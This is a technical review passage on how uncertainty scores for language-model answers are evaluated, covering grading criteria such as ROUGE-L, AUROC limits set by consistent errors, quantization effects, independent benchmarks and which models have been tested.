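If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" contains that word and five others. Its ROUGE-L score, calculated as usual by balancing precision and recall, is 0.29, so the rule marks it wrong. If the reference is "Paris is the capital of France", the answer "Rome is the capital of France" scores 0.83, and the rule marks it right.

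Mistakes like these can make a useless uncertainty score look good. Suppose a model gives five short answers and five long ones, and four of each are right. Answer length then predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.50. If the marking rule marks all five long answers wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.92, although length is still unrelated to whether an answer is true.

Several existing uncertainty scores depend on answer length, including answer probabilities without a length correction. Entailment scores can also depend on it, because each extra detail in an answer might prevent two samples from entailing each other. If the rule for labelling correctness wrongly rejects long answers, these scores will probably appear to predict errors better than they do.

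Researchers often don't state their criterion for a correct answer, according to Liang and colleagues (citing Janiak and colleagues, 2025, and Santilli and colleagues, 2025). Some require an exact match and others an equivalent meaning, but surveys and papers compare the results as if they measured the same thing. A difference of 0.02 in AUROC between two papers therefore means very little. Even within one paper, the ranking of methods may depend on the criterion, so it would help to repeat the comparison with a second one.

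### When all the samples are wrong

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, a low uncertainty score describes the spread accurately. The score is misleading only when someone uses it as a measure of confidence.

Every score based on differences between answers gives identical answers its lowest value, and this puts a limit on AUROC. Let s be the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree. Then

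```
AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2
```

A wrong answer with the lowest possible uncertainty score can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. The maximum AUROC is lower still if some right answers have varied samples, because the consistent errors then rank below them. If s is the share of wrong answers whose samples all agree, and r is the same share for right answers, the maximum is 1 − s(1 − r/2). With s at 20% and r at 60%, even a perfect ranking of the remaining answers gives an AUROC of only 0.86.

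The same formula implies that s can't exceed 2(1 − AUROC), so we can use a published AUROC to calculate the largest possible share of consistent errors among wrong answers. Dong and colleagues report that LGU has an AUROC of 0.922 on TriviaQA and 0.740 on SQuAD with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024. Consistent errors could therefore make up at most about 16% of wrong answers on TriviaQA and 52% on SQuAD. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and are subject to sampling error in the AUROC values and any mistakes in the marks.

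Liang and colleagues think some of the missing information may be available inside the model. They describe four places to observe uncertainty: each network component's updates, the resulting hidden states, the next-token probabilities, and the meanings of the answers. Each is calculated from the one before, so information can be lost at every step but not gained.

In their example of a mathematics question with consistently wrong answers, the hidden state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty, although the answers showed none. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is very small, and the example is only an illustration. Looking at meanings can also help. When they asked the same model for an opinion, it expressed a single view in many different ways, so its token probabilities gave a misleading impression of uncertainty.

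How much information is lost by leaving out token probabilities depends on the task. In the TriviaQA test described earlier, adding them to the grouped meanings raised the AUROC by only 0.013. Token probabilities also can't reveal an error if the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

Researchers can also reword the question between samples or sample from several versions of the model's parameters. This might expose a wrong answer that the model repeats only under one wording or one set of parameters, but it won't help with an error that all the versions share, such as a common misconception learned from their training data.

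### When the samples change

Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to error. For the questions with several acceptable answers, McCabe and colleagues found a low correlation between the number of meanings in 100 responses and the number of possible right answers, so the amount of harmless variation is hard to predict. For example, a model may name the same two or three Beethoven compositions every time, although hundreds would be correct.

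Chance also affects which answers appear in the samples. Suppose a model answers "in 1926" with probability 0.9 and "in the 1920s" with probability 0.1. There is a 35% chance that all ten samples give the year, in which case the directed eigenvalue score is 1.00. If one sample gives the decade, the score rises to 1.90, or to only about 1.29 with softened probabilities and word overlap, as in the D-UE experiments. LGU remains at zero in both cases.

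An experiment by Dong and colleagues indicates how much results can change when a model produces a new set of answers. They ran Llama 3 8B at full precision and with its parameters rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory. These are the AUROC values on SQuAD:

| Precision | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.655 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
| 8-bit | 0.700 | 0.737 | 0.742 |
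| 4-bit | 0.725 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

Rounding the parameters is unlikely to have made errors easier to detect. Much of the change is probably chance, since each value has a margin of error of about 0.05. Semantic entropy's score changed by 0.07, which is as large as LGU's biggest reported gain over it. Comparing methods on the same answers removes some of this noise, but LGU's lead over semantic entropy still fell from 0.059 to 0.027, and the ranking of LGU and kernel language entropy reversed twice.

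### Independent comparisons

McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 scores, including their own, across five models and three sets of questions. They had no obvious stake in how the other scores ranked. Entropy without grouping ranked third or fourth, above ordinary semantic entropy, which ranked between seventh and eleventh.

This is surprising because Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat entropy without grouping by about 0.1 in AUROC. The two studies used different models, questions and judges. A dependence on answer length might also have helped the ungrouped score, but the ranking alone doesn't show this. The advantage of grouping by meaning may not carry over to every setting, and there is even less reason to assume that adding entailment directions between meanings helps.

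Directed scores are mostly absent from independent benchmarks, apart from the test of D-UE by Yaldiz and colleagues described earlier.

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different use of language models, automatically grading students' work. Its benchmark covers essays, natural science, chemistry and mathematics, and uses only methods that repeat the same request. The model chooses a grade from a fixed list and explains its choice.

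Some of their scores use only the grades. Suppose a model grades the same answer ten times on a four-point scale, and the grades occur either 5, 4, 1 and 0 times or 5, 2, 2 and 1 times:

| Uncertainty score | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the share of the most common grade | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| One minus the gap between the two most common grades | 0.90 | 0.70 |

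Entropy is higher for the second set because it contains more disagreement overall, but the gap measure is higher for the first, where two grades are almost tied. None of these scores uses the order of the grades, so confusing "fully correct" with "partially correct" counts as much as confusing it with "irrelevant".

Entailment can't add anything here if the program compares only the grades, since each grade excludes the others. It could be used on the explanations, but Li and colleagues warn that measures of semantic distance may not work well on them, because right and wrong gradings discuss the same question and will look similar.

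### Which models have been tested

Da and colleagues tested D-UE on Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, and Yaldiz and colleagues added Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Dong and colleagues tested LGU on eight open models. The largest was Qwen3-32B, and most of the others date from 2023 or 2024. McCabe and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models with more than 12 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were used to test SeSE, are the closest to the models people use in late 2026.

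Newer language models are much more capable than the ones Da and colleagues used. Liang and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which language models helped find counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Newer models probably give fewer of the fragments that Da and colleagues had to rewrite, so any benefit to D-UE from rewriting may be smaller.

The effect on the scores themselves is harder to predict. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be more consistent, in which case sampling would detect a smaller share of them. Better models could also give general answers more often when they lack the details, which would make the direction of entailment more informative.

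Testing this will take more questions than before. For a score with an AUROC of 0.85, a test of 400 questions has a margin of error of about 0.04 if the model gets half of them wrong. If it gets only 20 wrong, the margin is about 0.1, which is larger than most of the differences between methods that these papers report.
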